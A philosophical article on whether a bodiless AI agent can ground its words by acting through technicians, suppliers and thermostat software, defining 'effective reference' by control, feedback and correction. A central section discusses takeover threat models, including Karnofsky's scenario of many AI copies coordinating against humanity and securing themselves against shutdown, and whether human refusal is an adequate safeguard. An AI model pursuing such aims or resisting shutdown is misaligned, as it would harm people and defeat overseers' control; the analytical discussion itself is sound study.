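# Whether an AI agent can borrow its contact with the physical world from people, software and automated laboratories

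## What it means for an agent's words to be about physical things

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model, today usually a large language model, to choose actions, carry them out and respond to what happens. Most agents have no body. They send messages and commands, and people, other programs and machines do the physical work. Grounding is whatever connects a word, a number or an internal state to the thing it is about. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether a computer program can have grounding, and whether it would need senses and limbs to get it. Agents that order physical work make this a practical question, because the people and devices that do the work already have a connection to things, and the agent may be able to borrow that connection.

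Suppose an agent needs three batches of sugar solution at 60 °C. It orders the first from a supplier who delivers warm liquids in insulated containers. For the second, it writes to a technician in a rented laboratory and asks for the beaker on bench 3 to be at 60 °C by noon. For the third, it sends the number 60 to a thermostat program that controls a heater under a steel vessel. By noon all three liquids are within a degree of 60 °C, although the agent has touched none of them.

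People agreed on the Celsius scale long ago and instrument makers calibrate thermometers to it, so the agent can refer to a particular temperature with "60 °C" just by using the term as everybody else does. Each message is tied to its liquid in a different way. The supplier knows which batch to heat from the order, and the technician can look at the bench. The command to the thermostat program contains a number and a device address but doesn't mention the sugar solution. It is about the solution only because somebody put the temperature probe in that vessel. If the technician moves the probe and heater to a vessel of oil, the same command sets the oil's temperature. If the program's makers chose Fahrenheit, the same 60 leaves the solution at about 16 °C. The agent's text would be identical in all these cases, so at least some of what ties it to a particular liquid at a particular temperature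 lies outside the agent.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do next. Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software. The textbook calls this software a harness, but it is also commonly called a scaffold, the term used below. The scaffold writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress.

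In the thermostat case, a turn starts when the model produces a line of text in a fixed format, with the name of a command, a vessel and the value 60. The scaffold extracts this line from the model's answer and sends it to the thermostat program's interface, or API, which is the set of commands, fields and replies through which one program can use another. The program switches on the heater, which warms the liquid. The probe measures the temperature, the program sends the reading back, and the scaffold adds it to the text that the model receives next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as a loop of thought, action and observation, following ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. If the value field accepts only bare numbers and the model has written "60 °C", the interface returns an error message, which the scaffold also passes to the model so that it can try again.

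The thermostat program and its heater together act as an intermediary, meaning the person, program or machine that turns an instruction into a physical change. The return channel is the route by which the reading comes back. With the technician, the loop is slower, the intermediary is a person, and the return channel is a reply in ordinary prose, perhaps with a photograph of the thermometer. The supplier may send only a delivery note. Even a good return channel loses detail before it reaches the model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Scaffolds therefore summarise older results, and an hour later a reading of 57.4 °C may appear only as "heating under way".

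In what follows, the agent is the model plus its scaffold, and the supplier, the technician and the thermostat program are outside it. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an ability missing from the bare model may appear once the scaffold is in place. They compare the scaffold's stored notes to the notebook in an argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that a notebook its owner reliably consults is part of the owner's thinking. Someone could go further and count the technician as part of the agent, but then the agent would have hands by definition, and the question of whether it can do without them would no longer arise.

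### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was criticizing a theory of the mind, popular at the time, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. A symbol system contains physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for combining them. The rules depend only on the shapes of the tokens, but people can interpret the whole system as being about something.

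Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard as a second language, although people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on their first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible as a first language, because looking up one string of unknown characters would only lead to another, without end. Harnad adds in a footnote that even the entire literature of the language would not help. This remark has become central to the dispute because developers now train language models on roughly an entire literature.

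The example rests on a distinction between two ways of having meaning. The words in a book mean something because readers and writers mean something by them. Harnad calls such meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads and contrasts it with meaning that is intrinsic to the system. Philosophers often call these derived and original meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) test for original meaning by asking whether any meaning would remain without outside interpreters. A word that ants happen to trace in the sand fails this test. A photocopied letter raises no puzzle, because its author meant something by it. But a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before, including the agent's note to the technician, so we can't explain their meaning by pointing to an author.

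Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a state's meaning can be original, that is, independent of interpreters, and still depend on causes and a history in the outside world. Their view allows for an agent to get original meaning through other people, but does not show that any agent does.

In 1990 Harnad rejected the idea that symbols could be connected to the world simply by hooking a symbol system up to cameras and other peripheral devices, because it "radically underestimates the difficulty" of picking out the things that symbols refer to. An agent that reaches the world through a technician seems to be the same arrangement with a person in place of the camera. Harnad proposed that a system must build its basic symbols on its own senses. It needs internal copies of what falls on its sensory surfaces, to tell inputs apart, and learned feature detectors, to recognise a horse as a horse.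 Further symbols can then inherit grounding from these. Somebody who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a striped horse, can identify a zebra at first sight. But this inheritance takes place within one system. The agent in the 60 °C case would have to inherit grounding from another person's symbols, and Harnad's 1990 scheme has no provision for that.

Language models compute with long lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of classical symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these systems face an analogous problem of what could connect the vectors to things in the world, and not merely to other vectors. To show why someone might think nothing does, they restate a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). A super-intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages,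 then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never encountered a coconut as the thing the word "coconut" stands for. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway needed practical help with unfamiliar objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this, given how well current models answer such questions, so in their version the octopus succeeds. Its messages still seem to mean nothing apart from what the castaways read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject this intuition for language models.

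Unlike the octopus, an agent can send a command and find out what happened. Van Duijn and colleagues accept that this weakens the octopus argument, but they note that the feedback arrives mostly as text. They add that it changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) only if developers later train the model on records of these interactions. They know of no test of whether acting through tools changes a model's internal representations.

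Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because they exploit content that people have already grounded. Their formal model compares two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. For a situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) the set that a person draws from the model's output. The output is sound when

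P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

and a hallucination is any proposition in P_AI(*h*) that is missing from P_human(*h*). People also have a direct link to the world through experience. The model has no such link, and its route ends with a human reader who interprets the output.

That last step fits the supplier and the technician, but it fits the thermostat program badly because the command reaches the heater without anybody reading it. Engineers did the interpreting in advance, when they decided what a number in that field would make the heater do. The command's meaning may still be derived, but it no longer depends on someone reading it when the agent acts.

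### Five senses of grounding

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and the 60 °C case contains an example of each.

| Sense | What it connects | In the 60 °C case |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it picks out | "60 °C" in the message and the actual temperature of the solution |
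| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and its user's perceptions and movements | The technician's "60 °C" and the feel of a beaker too hot to hold for long |
| Relational | A word and other words | "60 °C", "140 °F", "hotter than 50 °C", "well below boiling" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of an expression | The technician asks whether the agent means the water bath or the beaker, and they settle on the beaker |
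| Epistemic | An expression and a store of recorded knowledge | The agent checks the supplier's data sheet to see whether the solution keeps at 60 °C |

Engineers often have something like the epistemic sense in mind. Van Duijn and colleagues describe tools as a grounding mechanism because searching the web or running code gives the model facts for its next step. Such facts are useful, but a data sheet is also text, so we can still ask what connects it to sugar solution.

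Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this objection to every sense except the referential one. Relational grounding only connects words to other words. Communicative grounding lets two speakers align what they mean, which presupposes that they mean something. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may come entirely from the inferences they permit. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026), a critic who holds that the problem remains unsolved for language models, agrees that only referential grounding connects words to things in the world.

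Their treatment of sensorimotor grounding is more open to dispute. They argue that it, too, connects one representation with another, a word with a sensory image, and leaves the link from the image to the object unexplained. Harnad had already answered this in 1990, arguing that the link from object to sensory image is purely causal, so nothing remains to interpret. Both positions require a causal link to the object, but they differ on whether it must run through the system's own senses or can run through instruments and other people.

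A causal link is not enough for a state to represent something, because every effect carries information about its cause. Smoke carries information about fire, and the height of the liquid in a thermometer carries information about the sugar solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the system must also use that information, and that it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Their full account adds a history of selection, in which training kept the state because the information it carried helped the system succeed.

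### Two questions about the agent

Two terms, neither standard in the literature, help describe an agent that acts through others. An agent has borrowed grounding when it is connected to things only because the people or devices it works through already are. Floridi and colleagues describe something close to this, but they mean borrowing through human-made content. The agent in the 60 °C case borrows a second time when it acts, from a technician's eyes and a calibrated probe. An agent has effective reference, which is a practical notion, when its instructions reliably bring about the outcomes they describe and its errors can be reported back to it and corrected.

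The first question is whether borrowed grounding gives an agent effective reference. In the example, all three liquids reached 60 °C, which is some evidence of reliability, although three successes are not many. It is less certain that the agent could correct its mistakes. The thermostat program returns a fresh reading, which could reveal an error, but a delivery note that copies "60 °C" from the order form would look the same if the liquid had arrived cold.

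The second question is whether an agent with effective reference still needs a body, meaning sensorimotor grounding of its own. Harnad, who still regards language models as ungrounded, considers the senses central. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, and they kept this position in the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which a journal published in February 2026. In a post about the published paper, they argue that a language model attached to a robot gains no new power to refer merely because another subsystem moves. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that hires a technician, which is a difficulty for the idea of borrowing. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether content in such arrangements belongs to the model, to the whole scaffold or to the tool-using loop over time.

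Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Harnad wrote in 1990 that symbol grounding is a problem only for people who want to model the mind. An automated dictionary can do its job without its symbols meaning anything to it. But he suspected that machines might perform better with grounding, especially in robotics and machine vision, where they have to deal with physical things.

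## The argument that an AI without a body is no physical danger, and the reply

Whether an agent can borrow its contact with the physical world matters to a wider dispute about catastrophic risk. Some researchers fear that a very capable AI could pursue its own goals and overpower humanity. A common objection is that such an AI would be software, with no hands and no experience of the physical things it would have to deal with. The usual reply is that it could get others to do the physical work. Both sides rely on assumptions about grounding that they seldom state.

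### The sceptical argument

Put as premises, the objection runs as follows.

1. To pursue a physical goal in a dangerous way, an agent must grasp the physical things that the goal concerns.
2. Only bodily contact with physical things gives an agent that grasp.
3. Software agents have no bodily contact with anything.
4. Therefore software agents cannot pursue physical goals in a dangerous way, and people who fear them overstate the danger.

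This argument is a reconstruction. Each premise has defenders, but few of them would accept the whole argument. Venkatesh Rao comes closest in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-3. Rao accepts what he calls normal engineering risks, such as drones that kill people, medical software that misreads X-rays and trading algorithms that lose billions. He rejects the fear that a superintelligent machine will turn on humanity. He argues that this fear makes sense only if the machine has experience (in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is "something it is like" to be the machine) and if that experience puts it in closer touch with reality than ours does.

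Rao thinks two properties help such experience arise. A machine is situated if it occupies a particular position in space and time, with a boundary between it and everything else. It is embodied if it consists of matter that it cares about and tries to protect or extend. A child has both properties and gradually learns to tell itself from the world. Rao regards the internet's text and images as a junk-heap of recorded sensations without distance, materials or physics, and thinks a model that learns from them can have a dream-like experience at best.

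This supports the claim that dangerous pursuit needs a grasp of things, and partly supports the claim that only a body can provide it. But Rao calls a robot body only one way to get a "worldlike" experience. He even allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a bodiless program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He is really asking for training that has the structure of a world. A reader of the essay asked whether, on this view, researchers who trained AIs in robot bodies could end up with systems that plan, invent and get things done as people do. If they could, the lack of a body offers no lasting protection, because it is only a feature of present designs. Rao thinks a machine that deserves special fear is about as likely as the discovery that ghosts are real, but he gives no separate argument for this estimate.

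Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected many other versions of the objection. They wrote the survey to rebut the sceptics, and their summaries are brief. One claim, which goes back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that a machine cannot be intelligent without a body, a childhood and a culture. Another, from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, draws on embodied cognition, the theory that concepts depend on the body. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer the claim about childhood and culture by calling it a bet against human ingenuity, which is a reason for caution but does not show that a body is unnecessary.

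The blogger Curtis Yarvin, also in the survey, holds that intelligence can only guess at patterns and that the ability to run experiments in physical reality is what counts. His point concerns evidence, so a hired laboratory might satisfy it. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write on the ethics of computing, say that a machine can act only if its software contains a command and the command is "connected to embodied actuators". This is true, but it supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because the command can reach an actuator that belongs to somebody else, as it does with the heater in the 60 °C case.

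Another objection is to the word "pursue". In *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI*, Schlienger (2025) draws on the philosopher Jacques Derrida to argue that code is a language in the same sense as human writing. A program, like a letter, can work in its author's absence and in a new setting, but its meaning still comes from the people who write, build and run it. Schlienger concludes that machines are extensions of human thought: "The computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand." The University of the Arts Helsinki, where Schlienger works, titled its summary of the paper "AI does not threaten the world, but humans do". A writer for the Internet Governance Project takes a similar view, that AI "cares" only about what we tell it to.

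Schlienger's account fits the thermostat program, whose commands mean what its engineers decided. It fits the agent less well, because no programmer wrote the particular command for 60. Some critics think his argument covers only simple if-then programs. Schlienger replies that greater complexity adds more signal paths but no new kind of meaning. This reply defends his view of where meaning comes from, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, chose the outcome. Schlienger denies that machines are autonomous but accepts that technologies can be dangerous.

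Other sceptics doubt that sufficiently capable machines are possible. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that no computer could equal human intelligence, because mathematics cannot model the brain and nervous system in a way that a computer could run. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Whoever is right, an agent doesn't need a model of a technician's brain to order work from the technician, so the question of whether it can borrow physical contact from people still arises.

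### The reply

The answer to the sceptics can also be put as premises.

1. People, programs and machines already connect instructions to physical outcomes.
2. A software agent can give them instructions.
3. If the agent uses them reliably and can correct its errors, it has effective reference.
4. Effective reference is all the grasp of physical things that a dangerous pursuit of physical goals requires.
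5. Therefore a software agent can pursue physical goals in a dangerous way without a body.

People who give this reply accept that software agents have no bodily contact with anything, but deny that they need any to be physically dangerous. The best-known of them do not use the term "effective reference", and mostly argue directly from the use of intermediaries to the danger.

Holden Karnofsky replies to this argument in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He first describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of an AI with "cognitive superpowers", far better than people at research, persuasion, making money and planning. An AI could use any of these abilities through a screen. Karnofsky then argues that AIs could be dangerous even with roughly human abilities, if each could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. Without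 bodies, he says, they could still find human allies, operate machines remotely and earn money. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we should worry about disembodied AIs just as we should worry about those people.

Karnofsky's analogy illustrates that people can have physical effects from far away with only a keyboard. But the people on the other planet have bodies, and they would bring their experience of handling things since childhood to every message they sent. A sceptic who thinks that understanding of the physical world comes from bodily contact can accept everything Karnofsky writes about these people and still deny that it applies to software. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs have human-like skills, which is part of what the sceptic disputes.

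Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a superintelligence would not need hands, because it could act through people and through machines that are already online. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy likewise answer Johnson and Verdicchio that an AI could hire people and use internet-connected devices.

The most recent and most careful version of the reply is in Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which treats "AI has no body" as one of several objections to catastrophic risk. They describe a body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. As evidence they cite ReAct, the loop of action and observation described earlier, and Toolformer, a 2023 method that trains a language model to choose calls to outside programs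 and use the results. They note that these studies show particular kinds of tool use under test conditions, and do not establish that an AI could reliably run critical infrastructure. They could have added that Toolformer's tools included a calculator, a translator and a calendar, none of which moves anything, so the study provides little evidence about an agent's skill with physical intermediaries.

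The premise most open to attack is that effective reference counts as sufficient grasp. Anyone who follows Rao in equating grasp with experience will reject it, but must then explain why a machine without experience could not do the same damage. The survey quotes the mathematician Olle Häggström's reply to the claim that AIs cannot be dangerous because they lack emotions: a heat-seeking missile feels no aggression and still steers towards its target. The missile presumably doesn't feel heat either, so the example also counts against the view that experience is necessary. But because the missile has its own heat sensor, the example doesn't settle whether contact with the physical world is necessary.

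An agent's effective reference may also be limited in range. It may have it when setting the temperature of a water bath but lack it for nearly everything else. A large physical project would run into things that no interface or job description had provided for, a difficulty central to Johannes Jaeger's argument about open-ended worlds. The premise is plausible for one kind of outcome at a time, but it needs much more support to cover the ambitions Karnofsky has in mind.

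### Causing effects, steering them and overcoming resistance

Writers on both sides tend to confuse three conclusions: that an agent without a body can cause physical effects, that it can bring about effects it has chosen, and that it can do so while people try to stop it. Evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

An agent can cause physical effects without understanding them. If a technician has moved the equipment, for example, an agent's command might heat oil without the agent knowing what it heated. Rao's normal engineering risks already include such effects, which can be serious. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an error can have large consequences without any planning against human opposition, and that a well-meaning user can do harm by following a mistaken recommendation. If "no physical danger" means that software without a body can't hurt anybody, the claim is false,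 and the sceptics discussed here do not make it.

Steering an outcome requires more, namely effective reference for that outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki write that capability, autonomy and access together give a system the potential for consequential action. Access depends on what somebody has connected the model to. A model with read-only access to a database cannot change the records, however well it can describe the change, so two copies of the same model can carry quite different risks if their access differs.

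Rao accepts that we can sensibly attribute a simple kind of intention to a thermostat tracking a setpoint, the value it has been set to hold. This concession helps the reply because the thermostat carries out the final step of control for the agent. Rao would have to explain why talk of aims stops making sense when a language model chooses the setpoint.

Getting past a person who resists is a different problem from heating a vessel of sugar solution. A technician with doubts can ask questions, stall or telephone a manager, and each calls for a different response. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term strategic competence for the ability to anticipate what other agents will do, allocate resources and revise plans when those agents push back. An AI's success with a thermostat is no evidence that it has this ability, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who describes an AI overcoming opposition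 must explain why it would.

Karnofsky's essay is entirely about this hardest case. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. In other writing the shift to this case is easier to miss. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a remark from a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article that an agent with full control of the internet could affect the world far more than one with full control of a sophisticated robot. The remark is probably right, but it assumes that the agent has already overcome everyone who wanted to keep it out, and gives no reason to think that it could.

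### Intermediaries who can refuse

The sceptic's strongest argument is that borrowed contact does give an agent effective reference, but only for as long as other people cooperate. Unlike a person's own hand, a technician can refuse a job. A supplier can notice something odd about an order, and the firm that runs a laboratory can close the customer's account. If they do, the agent can still write "60 °C", and the phrase still names a temperature, but no liquid gets warmer.

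Several writers support parts of this rejoinder. Magnus Vinding, whose critique of AI risk the survey discusses, points out that people do not generally design machines to repair and maintain themselves. He thinks it very unlikely that a single machine could become more powerful than a whole civilisation of people equipped with machines. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer and neuroscientist, says that people can always turn off a computer network, "even if painful". *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026), written at the International Labour Organization, describes AI as reliant on vast amounts of human labour throughout its lifecycle. The paper is about work rather than catastrophe, but if it is right, people could withhold the labour that keeps the model running as well as the labour that the model orders.

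The reply does not depend on a theory of meaning, which is much of its appeal. For the same reason, the answers to it are more about institutions than about minds.

One answer is that a power to refuse protects people only if whoever holds it is able to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki say a human reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse or stop the action. A reviewer with all four is a real safeguard, but one who approves requests routinely offers little protection. When a customer asks a technician to warm a beaker of sugar solution, the technician learns almost nothing about why the customer wants it done.

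Some intermediaries can refuse only what people have ruled out beforehand. The thermostat program accepts any value in its permitted range. Its engineers determined what it would refuse when they chose the range and decided who could send commands. Such limits have advantages over a human reviewer because they don't tire and they act at once. Sienicki and Sienicki value them for similar reasons, but warn that operators may widen a system's role over time, so the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of later ones.

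An organisation may also be unwilling to refuse, because it has the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to run essential services without it. Hawkins acknowledges that refusing may be painful, but the safeguard works only if the people in charge are willing to bear that pain. One firm's refusal also does not oblige its competitors to refuse.

Karnofsky replies that AIs could be very numerous, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computers used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He concedes that the possibility of being shut down would hinder hostile AIs, but expects that so large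 a group would find some way to secure itself. He also expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people often start fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

If the AIs had human-level skills and a common purpose, refusal by any single technician or firm would make little difference. But both conditions are assumptions of the essay. The calculation covers how many copies could run, not how many people would cooperate with them or for how long. Copies of one model might share its blind spots, and they would all depend, at least at first, on computers that people own and supply with electricity.

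Others put more weight on speed. *The Problem*, an online essay that argues against building superintelligence at all, points out that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human player in three days. If an AI's practical skill grew like that, the people it works through might have little time to notice and respond. One commenter objected that the essay's overall case relies on very fast progress of this kind. A more specific reason for doubt is that physical trials take time. AlphaGo Zero could play its practice games inside a computer, as fast as the hardware allowed. An agent that learns about sugar solutions through a technician has to wait for the technician to finish, and the liquid heats no faster than it would for anyone else. Simulation can replace some of those trials, but only where people already know enough about the materials to simulate them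 well. An agent that depends on intermediaries therefore learns more slowly, even when nobody refuses its requests.

The rejoinder is weakest when the intermediary's owner wants the work done. Schlienger warns that talk of autonomous AI can hide the people who use a machine as their proxy. If the person behind an agent also owns the laboratory, they will keep the agent's account open, and any refusal has to come from employees, suppliers or the authorities, as it would if that person gave the orders directly.

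## What counts as effective reference

A single success is weak evidence that an agent's instructions control anything. If the technician was already going to heat the beaker on bench 3 to 60 °C by noon, the agent's message contributed nothing, even though the outcome matches it. We also need to know what would have happened if the agent had asked for 40 °C, and what the agent would have done if the liquid had stayed cold.

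An agent has effective reference for a kind of outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. *Control*: if the agent changes its instruction, the outcome changes to match the new description.
2. *Feedback*: the return channel carries information about whether the outcome occurred.
3. *Correction*: the agent uses that information to put its errors right.

All three come in degrees, and an agent may meet them only at certain times, such as when a technician is on duty.

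### Changing the instruction

The control condition comes from a family of theories that treat a cause as a handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the basic idea: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl made "in the right way" precise with the notion of an intervention, which sets one variable from outside and leaves everything else alone except what follows from that variable. Pearl writes do(*X* = *x*) for an intervention that sets *X* to *x*. Let *X* be the agent's instruction, *d*(*x*) the outcome that the instruction *x* describes, and *Y* the actual outcome. The agent has control over a range of instructions if, for every *x* in that range,

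P(*Y* = *d*(*x*) | do(*X* = *x*)) is close to 1

in the circumstances in which the agent works.

The "do" in the formula matters because an instruction can match an outcome without causing it. Suppose the laboratory heats the beaker each day to a temperature printed in a timetable, and the agent, having read the timetable, always asks for that temperature. Instruction and outcome match every day, but if somebody replaced the agent's number with a random one, the beaker would still follow the timetable. The encyclopedia's example is a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because both depend on air pressure, though moving the dial by hand doesn't cause a storm.

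Woodward also requires that an intervention not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable it is meant to change. A placebo effect violates this requirement, because patients recover because they took a pill and not because of the drug in it. An agent's message asking for 60 °C could work the same way if it only reminded the technician to check the beaker against a protocol sheet that says 60 °C. A message asking for 40 °C would then produce 60 °C too.

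Causing a change is therefore not enough for effective reference. If the thermostat program works in Fahrenheit, raising the number from 60 to 70 warms the sugar solution by about 5.6 °C, but not to the temperature the agent described.

On the other hand, the agent does not have to be close to what it affects. Some rival theories require a cause to be linked to its effect by a continuous process that transfers energy or momentum. On such a theory, a command that warms a vessel by switching off its cooling would not strictly count as a cause. Woodward and Pearl would count it as one, because changing the command changes the temperature.

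The philosopher Ian Hacking used a related idea to argue that things nobody can see exist. *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* (Sankey, 2012) recounts how a friend told Hacking about an experiment that looked for free quarks by gradually changing the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium. The experimenters sprayed the ball with positrons to raise the charge and with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". He thought physicists could believe in electrons without trusting any particular theory of them, because they used electrons as tools to affect other things. Similarly, the agent cannot see a sugar solution and may have a poor theory of it, but it can still change the solution's temperature reliably.

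Sankey makes two criticisms of Hacking that also apply to the agent. One is about reference. If a word means only "whatever causes this effect", it refers successfully whenever something causes the effect. But scientists have introduced words, such as "phlogiston", that turned out to refer to nothing, so some description must help to fix what a word refers to. Likewise, if the agent's command meant only "warm whatever this heater warms", it would succeed even if the heater warmed the vessel of oil. There must be a description that the outcome could fail to match. The command itself doesn't contain one, so the description must come from the agent's plan, in which the command is a step towards getting sugar solution to 60 °C.

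Sankey also objects that Hacking's argument is an inference from success, though Hacking denied this. On Sankey's reading, Hacking concludes that electrons are real because that best explains why the experiments work. An agent's record of successes is also only evidence of control, and something like the timetable might explain the same record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, Hacking himself worried that spraying was too thin a basis because it involves only the electron's charge. He put more weight on new devices that rely on various well-understood properties. A comparable test for the agent would be to use the warm solution for something else, such as dissolving a powder that stays solid in the cold.

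### Finding out and correcting

A report carries information about an outcome only if the probability of receiving the report depends on whether the outcome occurred. Many replies that agents receive barely meet this condition. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a command can be valid in form but wrong in meaning, so a call can succeed technically without being the correct action. The reply "accepted" is then evidence about the command, not about its physical result. For the same reason, τ-bench, a test of agents in retail and airline tasks, checks the final state of the database. An agent can sometimes make such a check itself. Van Duijn and colleagues mention an agent that deletes a file and then finds that it can no longer open the file, which is better evidence than a message saying "deleted".

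A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose each step in a laboratory procedure succeeds with probability 0.95. A sensor confirms 98 per cent of successes and, wrongly, 10 per cent of failures. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a confirmed step has really succeeded is

(0.95 × 0.98) / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.931 / 0.936 ≈ 0.995.

If the confirmation only echoes the command, like the delivery note copied from the order form, a failed step is as likely to be confirmed as a successful one, so the figure stays at 0.95. The difference is small for one step. But if the agent has to complete twenty independent steps and repeats each until it gets a confirmation, the chance that all twenty succeed is about 90 per cent with the sensor and 36 per cent with the echo. With the sensor, the agent needs only one or two extra attempts on average.

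The calculation assumes that repeating a step does no harm. That is true of heating a liquid that is already warm enough, but not of adding a second dose of acid. The sensor misses 2 per cent of successes, so about 30 per cent of the attempts it fails to confirm have actually worked. In about a third of runs, the agent would repeat at least one step that had already succeeded. If every such repeat ruins the product, the chance of a good run drops from 90 to about 60 per cent.

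The assumption of independence also matters, because repeating a step doesn't help when the same fault affects every reading. A probe that has slipped out of the vessel may indicate the same failure every time, and indicators in real plants have misled people in this way.

An agent could tell a sensor reading from an echo of its own command by asking the technician to drop some ice into the vessel. The reading would dip if it came from a sensor and stay at 60 if it were an echo. Asking for a different temperature would not help, because an echo would change to match the new command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes a similar argument from Hacking, that when the theory of the microscope changed, people kept their confidence in its images partly because experimenters manipulate the object they are looking at.

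Good information is useless to an agent that doesn't act on it. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) gives an example from the home of its author, the computer scientist John McCarthy. Part of the house was too hot, although the thermostats had the temperature right. A valve had stuck, so the command to shut off the hot water had no effect, and nothing in the system compared its commands with their results. The household turned everything off until the house had cooled, then let both parts warm up together. McCarthy remarks that the system was physically able to do this too. A more advanced system would detect whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them.

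### Reference and understanding without control

Words can refer to things that the speaker has no control over. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that a language model's words may refer because the text it learned from has a history of use by people. This argument doesn't require the model to be able to affect the things its words refer to. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) gives Napoleon and black holes as examples of things that people refer to without having perceived them, and nobody can act on Napoleon now. So an agent can have semantic reference without effective reference.

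Control is also possible without understanding, as a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle illustrates. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) describes a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Some critics replied that a computer would understand if it sat inside a robot that could see and move. Searle responds by imagining himself inside that robot, where some of the incoming symbols come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones drive the motors, though he doesn't know this. With good enough rules, the robot would go where it should and correct its course. It could meet all three conditions for effective reference even if Searle is right that it would understand nothing.

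### Four thought experiments

In each of these cases, something goes wrong between the agent and the thing it is trying to affect. A human manager at a desk with the same messages and screens is a point of comparison.

If somebody cuts the wire between the thermostat program and the heater, the agent loses control of the heater but still gets feedback, because the probe shows the liquid cooling. The agent, like the manager, can then correct the problem only if it has another way to act, such as messaging the technician.

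If somebody cuts the return wire instead, the agent may keep control for a while, but it gets no feedback and can't correct mistakes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a person in this situation, who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, argues that this director is the builder because the director settles what to do next, and that physical involvement doesn't matter. This supports the idea that someone can act through others' hands. But Anscombe had to give the director a superhuman imagination to replace the missing perception. An ordinary manager would start giving wrong orders soon after a bricklayer first made a mistake, and so would the agent.

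Suppose someone has switched the labels on two bottles of colourless liquid, one holding dilute hydrochloric acid and the other salt water. The agent asks for acid, and the technician adds salt water. The agent's word "acid" still means acid, but control fails. The instruction does make a difference, since asking for salt water would have produced acid. Whether feedback also fails depends on what the technician reports. A photograph of the label would only repeat the word "acid", but a pH reading would reveal the mistake, and the agent could then ask for the other bottle. The manager would also have ordered the wrong bottle, and the technician used it despite being able to see and handle both.

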